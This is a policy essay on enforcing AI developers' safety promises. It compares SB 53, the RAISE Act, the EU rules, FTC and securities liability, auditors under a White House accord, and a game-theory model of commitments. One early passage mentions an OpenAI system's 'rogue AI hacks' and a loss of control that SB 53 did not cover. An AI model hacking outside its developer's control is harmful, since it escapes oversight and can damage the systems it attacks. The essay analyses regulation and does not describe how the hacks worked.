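The fines are the weakest part of the law. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. By the earlier rough estimate, delaying a model for a quarter would cost Anthropic $5.4 billion, so the state would have to prove at least 5,400 violations for the fines to match that.

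An investigation can hurt a developer more than the fine, because it produces documents and news coverage. In September 2026, California subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). But Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 itself didn't cover OpenAI's hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this gap a mistake. The law requires developers to report a loss of control to the state only if it causes death or injury.

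### Following a policy and having a strong one

Suppose developer A promises not to release a model until its filters stop 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon. Developer B promises to apply "appropriate" filters. Both then release models with filters that stop 90%. A has broken the law and B probably hasn't, although their models are equally dangerous.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. It also lists provisions that the sponsors dropped to meet opponents' concerns, including independent audits from 2030 and a maximum fine of $10 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology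 industry. Anthropic supported the bill.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and, like California's, relies on published frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted such a law.

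The European Union comes closer to requiring a strong policy. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, whether or not they sign the Code. A company that signs must decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risks fall within that level. The company writes its own criteria, but the European Commission can object to them.

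| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signs the Code |
| Must the safeguards be adequate? | No | No | Yes, under the Act's duty to mitigate risks |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
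| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Act gave the Commission power to impose these fines from August 2026. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion, which is less than the estimated cost of a quarter's delay but about two thousand times California's maximum for a single violation.

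### Liability for what a company says

Older laws also punish companies for misleading people, and they apply to any subject a company chooses to talk about. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

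The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

This test fits some safety commitments better than others. A parent may choose a chatbot because the company said it had tested the product with children. A programmer who pays for Claude because it writes good code probably never relied on Anthropic's promise to pause. The people who did rely on that promise were mostly researchers, critics and officials, and the law on deceptive practices gives them little help.

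FTC enforcement works best on specific claims. In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of telling users that their meetings had end-to-end encryption, when Zoom held keys that could have let it see the meetings. Investigators could check that claim against the software. Zoom settled without paying a fine, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception. It can fine a company that violates an earlier settlement, and Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle such a charge. A developer that has already settled with the FTC would have much more to lose from its next misleading statement.

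The inquiry may do less to protect commitments than its size suggests. Anthropic has said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how the company designs its models. If careful and careless companies both bear those costs, neither has an extra reason to keep its word. The FTC will raise *L*, the loss from breaking a commitment, only if it treats companies that misled people more harshly than those that didn't.

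When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its investors became a second group with a right to sue. Those who bought shares under its prospectus can claim compensation for a false statement in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, investors generally have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. In both cases, the statement must be one a reasonable investor would have thought important.

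Courts usually reject claims based on broad aspirations. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, promoted the company's code of ethics and resigned in 2010 after violating it. Shareholders sued, but a federal appeals court held in 2017 that a code of ethics expresses ideals and doesn't guarantee that everyone will live up to them. The coal company Massey Energy, by contrast, had given investors a specific figure, the rate of accidents that kept its miners off work. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, a court let shareholders sue over the company's safety statements, including that rate, and the case settled for $265 million.

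A judge can check a stated accident rate against the company's records, but can't do the same with a promise to take safety seriously. OpenAI's "aspirational north star" and the goals in Anthropic's roadmap would therefore be hard to sue over. But if a listed developer told investors it had run a particular test on every model before release, when it had skipped one, it could face the same kind of claim as Massey.

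Warnings can create liability too. In 2021 the same appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for warning that a security problem might happen when it allegedly knew that one already had. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. If it had kept writing "may" after concluding that it had met the threshold, it would have taken a legal risk.

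Securities law has a serious weakness as a way to enforce safety commitments, because investors can recover only what they have lost. If a developer breaks its policy to release a profitable model early, its shares may well rise. Shareholders would have a claim only later, if the model did serious harm, the price fell and the earlier statements proved false. The threat of such a suit therefore does little to discourage executives from releasing a model early, though it does give them a good reason to be truthful.

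### Who checks, who pays and what can they publish?

A regulator or shareholder can't act on a breach that only the developer knows about. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that tests whether the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that does the same, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

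The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

In December the companies agreed to dates, which makes the accord easier to check than many earlier pledges to the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until December 31 to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet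 the December hiring requirement by signing a contract before the auditor has examined anything.

The companies will choose and presumably pay these auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have the firm that designed its controls audit them, or leave its worst risks out of the audit. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments, so she would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but her criticism is sound because an auditor that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

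The best evidence on outside auditors comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid the firms that measured their pollution (Duflo et al., 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*). Those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. AI developers could likewise pay into a common fund and let somebody else pick the auditor. Repeating the measurements would be harder, because experts agree much more on how to measure smoke than on how to measure a model's safety.

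Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the reports. Directors may learn a great deal from them, but outsiders will have to judge the company's credibility from the fact that it hired an auditor.

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer with access like an employee's, so they could notice problems that visiting auditors with a fixed list of questions might miss. Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he wants legislation to require them as well as separate testing and auditing. California may act first. Legislators there want to station independent safety auditors inside the leading companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026).

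Working closely with a company for months can make an evaluator sympathetic to it, and a company that can end the arrangement has some power over what the evaluator writes. METR has in the past refused payment from developers for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and computing credits, and it still depends on developers for access. Anthropic could also redact METR's October assessment.

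These restrictions weaken deterrence. Suppose an evaluator detects 80% of breaches, but the developer can keep half of those findings from anyone who would act on them. Only 40% of breaches then lead to a penalty, the same share as before the evaluator arrived. Giving the evaluator a right to report any suspected violation to a regulator would bring the figure back to 80%, and the regulator could protect trade secrets by keeping the details confidential.

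### A model of promises backed by sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study what happens when developers can choose whether to make an enforceable promise. In its model, two developers race for a large prize. A reckless developer avoids the cost of safety precautions and moves faster than a safe one, 1.5 times as fast in the main example, but a disaster may wipe out everything it wins.

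The table shows roughly what a developer can expect if the risk of disaster is 50%. The full prize counts as 1, or 1.5 for reckless developers because they reach it sooner. The table omits small earnings along the way.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Developer is reckless | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Each developer does better by being reckless, whatever its rival does. But when both are reckless, each gets a payoff of 0.375, less than the 0.5 each would get if both chose safety. At a speed of 1.5, this conflict arises for risks between about 33% and 78%. Above that range, developers choose safety on their own, and below it, both gain from taking the risk.

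Han and colleagues then let developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both agree. If one cheats, its rival or an outside institution slows it down enough that it falls behind a safe developer (from a speed of 1.5 to 0.5 in the main example). A developer that refuses to commit can be reckless without punishment, but the willing developer then races recklessly too, so the refuser's payoff is 0.375 instead of the 0.75 it hoped for.

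One simulation had a population of 100 developers that tended to copy whoever was doing well. Where individual and shared interests conflicted, safe conduct was more common when developers could make commitments than when they could only punish recklessness. The improvement was clearest when punishing others greatly reduced the punisher's own payoff. At low risks, where punishing all recklessness would have held back useful work, developers could go fast by not committing. Developers that committed and then cheated survived mainly when punishment was inefficient. The results were similar when an institution did the punishing.

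This supports the idea that voluntary promises can work if breaking them has consequences, but the model generously assumes that everyone can see who has cheated and that the sanction arrives while the race is still on. A $1 million fine after a two-year lawsuit wouldn't slow a large developer. A court order that kept the offending AI system off the market for some weeks would be closer to the sanction in the model.

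The model also includes only the developers' gains and losses, so recklessness is the better outcome for all of them when the chance of disaster is as high as 30%. People outside the companies who might be hurt in the disaster would set the acceptable risk much lower. They would also object to willing developers becoming reckless themselves when others refuse to commit.

### Do penalties lead developers to promise less?

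Critics of SB 53's approach can argue that developers will write weaker policies if they can be fined for breaking strong ones. The theory supports them up to a point. Suppose a cautious developer gains 10 from being believed. Keeping its promise will probably cost it 6, but there is a 30% chance that competition will raise the cost to 36. If the penalty for a breach is 8, the developer will break the promise only if the cost rises. Its expected loss is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6, which is less than the gain of 10, so it makes the promise and has a 70% chance of keeping it. If a new law raises the penalty to 30, the expected loss rises to 13.2, so the developer doesn't make the promise, and the public loses one that the developer would probably have kept.

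A smaller increase in the penalty would have helped. The opportunist from the earlier example also gains 10 from being believed, so it stops promising once the penalty exceeds 10. The cautious developer keeps promising until the penalty reaches about 19. A penalty between those figures therefore deters only the developer that planned to cheat. Real penalties won't fit so neatly, but the objection applies mainly to very large penalties for promises that nobody can be sure of keeping, and California's fines are far smaller than that.

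Companies' conduct so far is mixed evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate document for their statutory obligations, and Williams and Freund identify Anthropic's as its Frontier Compliance Framework. A company with two documents can promise the state less than it promises the public, and its duty to comply may then cover only what it promised the state. The company can still be penalized for its public promises, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything it says about managing catastrophic risk. But a promise isn't a false statement if the company meant it at the time and later withdrew it openly.

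SB 53 probably had little to do with Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, even though the timing seems to support the objection. Anthropic dropped the promise less than two months after the law took effect, but staff were already discussing the change eight months before California enacted the law. A possible $1 million fine would also have been a weak reason to abandon a promise that might have cost billions to keep.

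Liability for specific statements is a stronger reason for caution. A lawyer who has read the Hewlett-Packard and Massey cases will advise a publicly traded developer to replace numbers and dates with aspirations. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power, for example, would be risky to put in a prospectus. If OpenAI used vaguer language in its next pledge, that pledge would be harder to check.

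Legislators can limit this retreat by setting a minimum that a developer can't escape by promising less. The European duty to mitigate systemic risks does this, because it applies even to a company that publishes a weak framework or refuses to sign the Code. The White House Accord also calls for minimum standards by the end of January, but these are internal. If the six companies write their own, a company worried about failing its audit can choose a standard it already meets.
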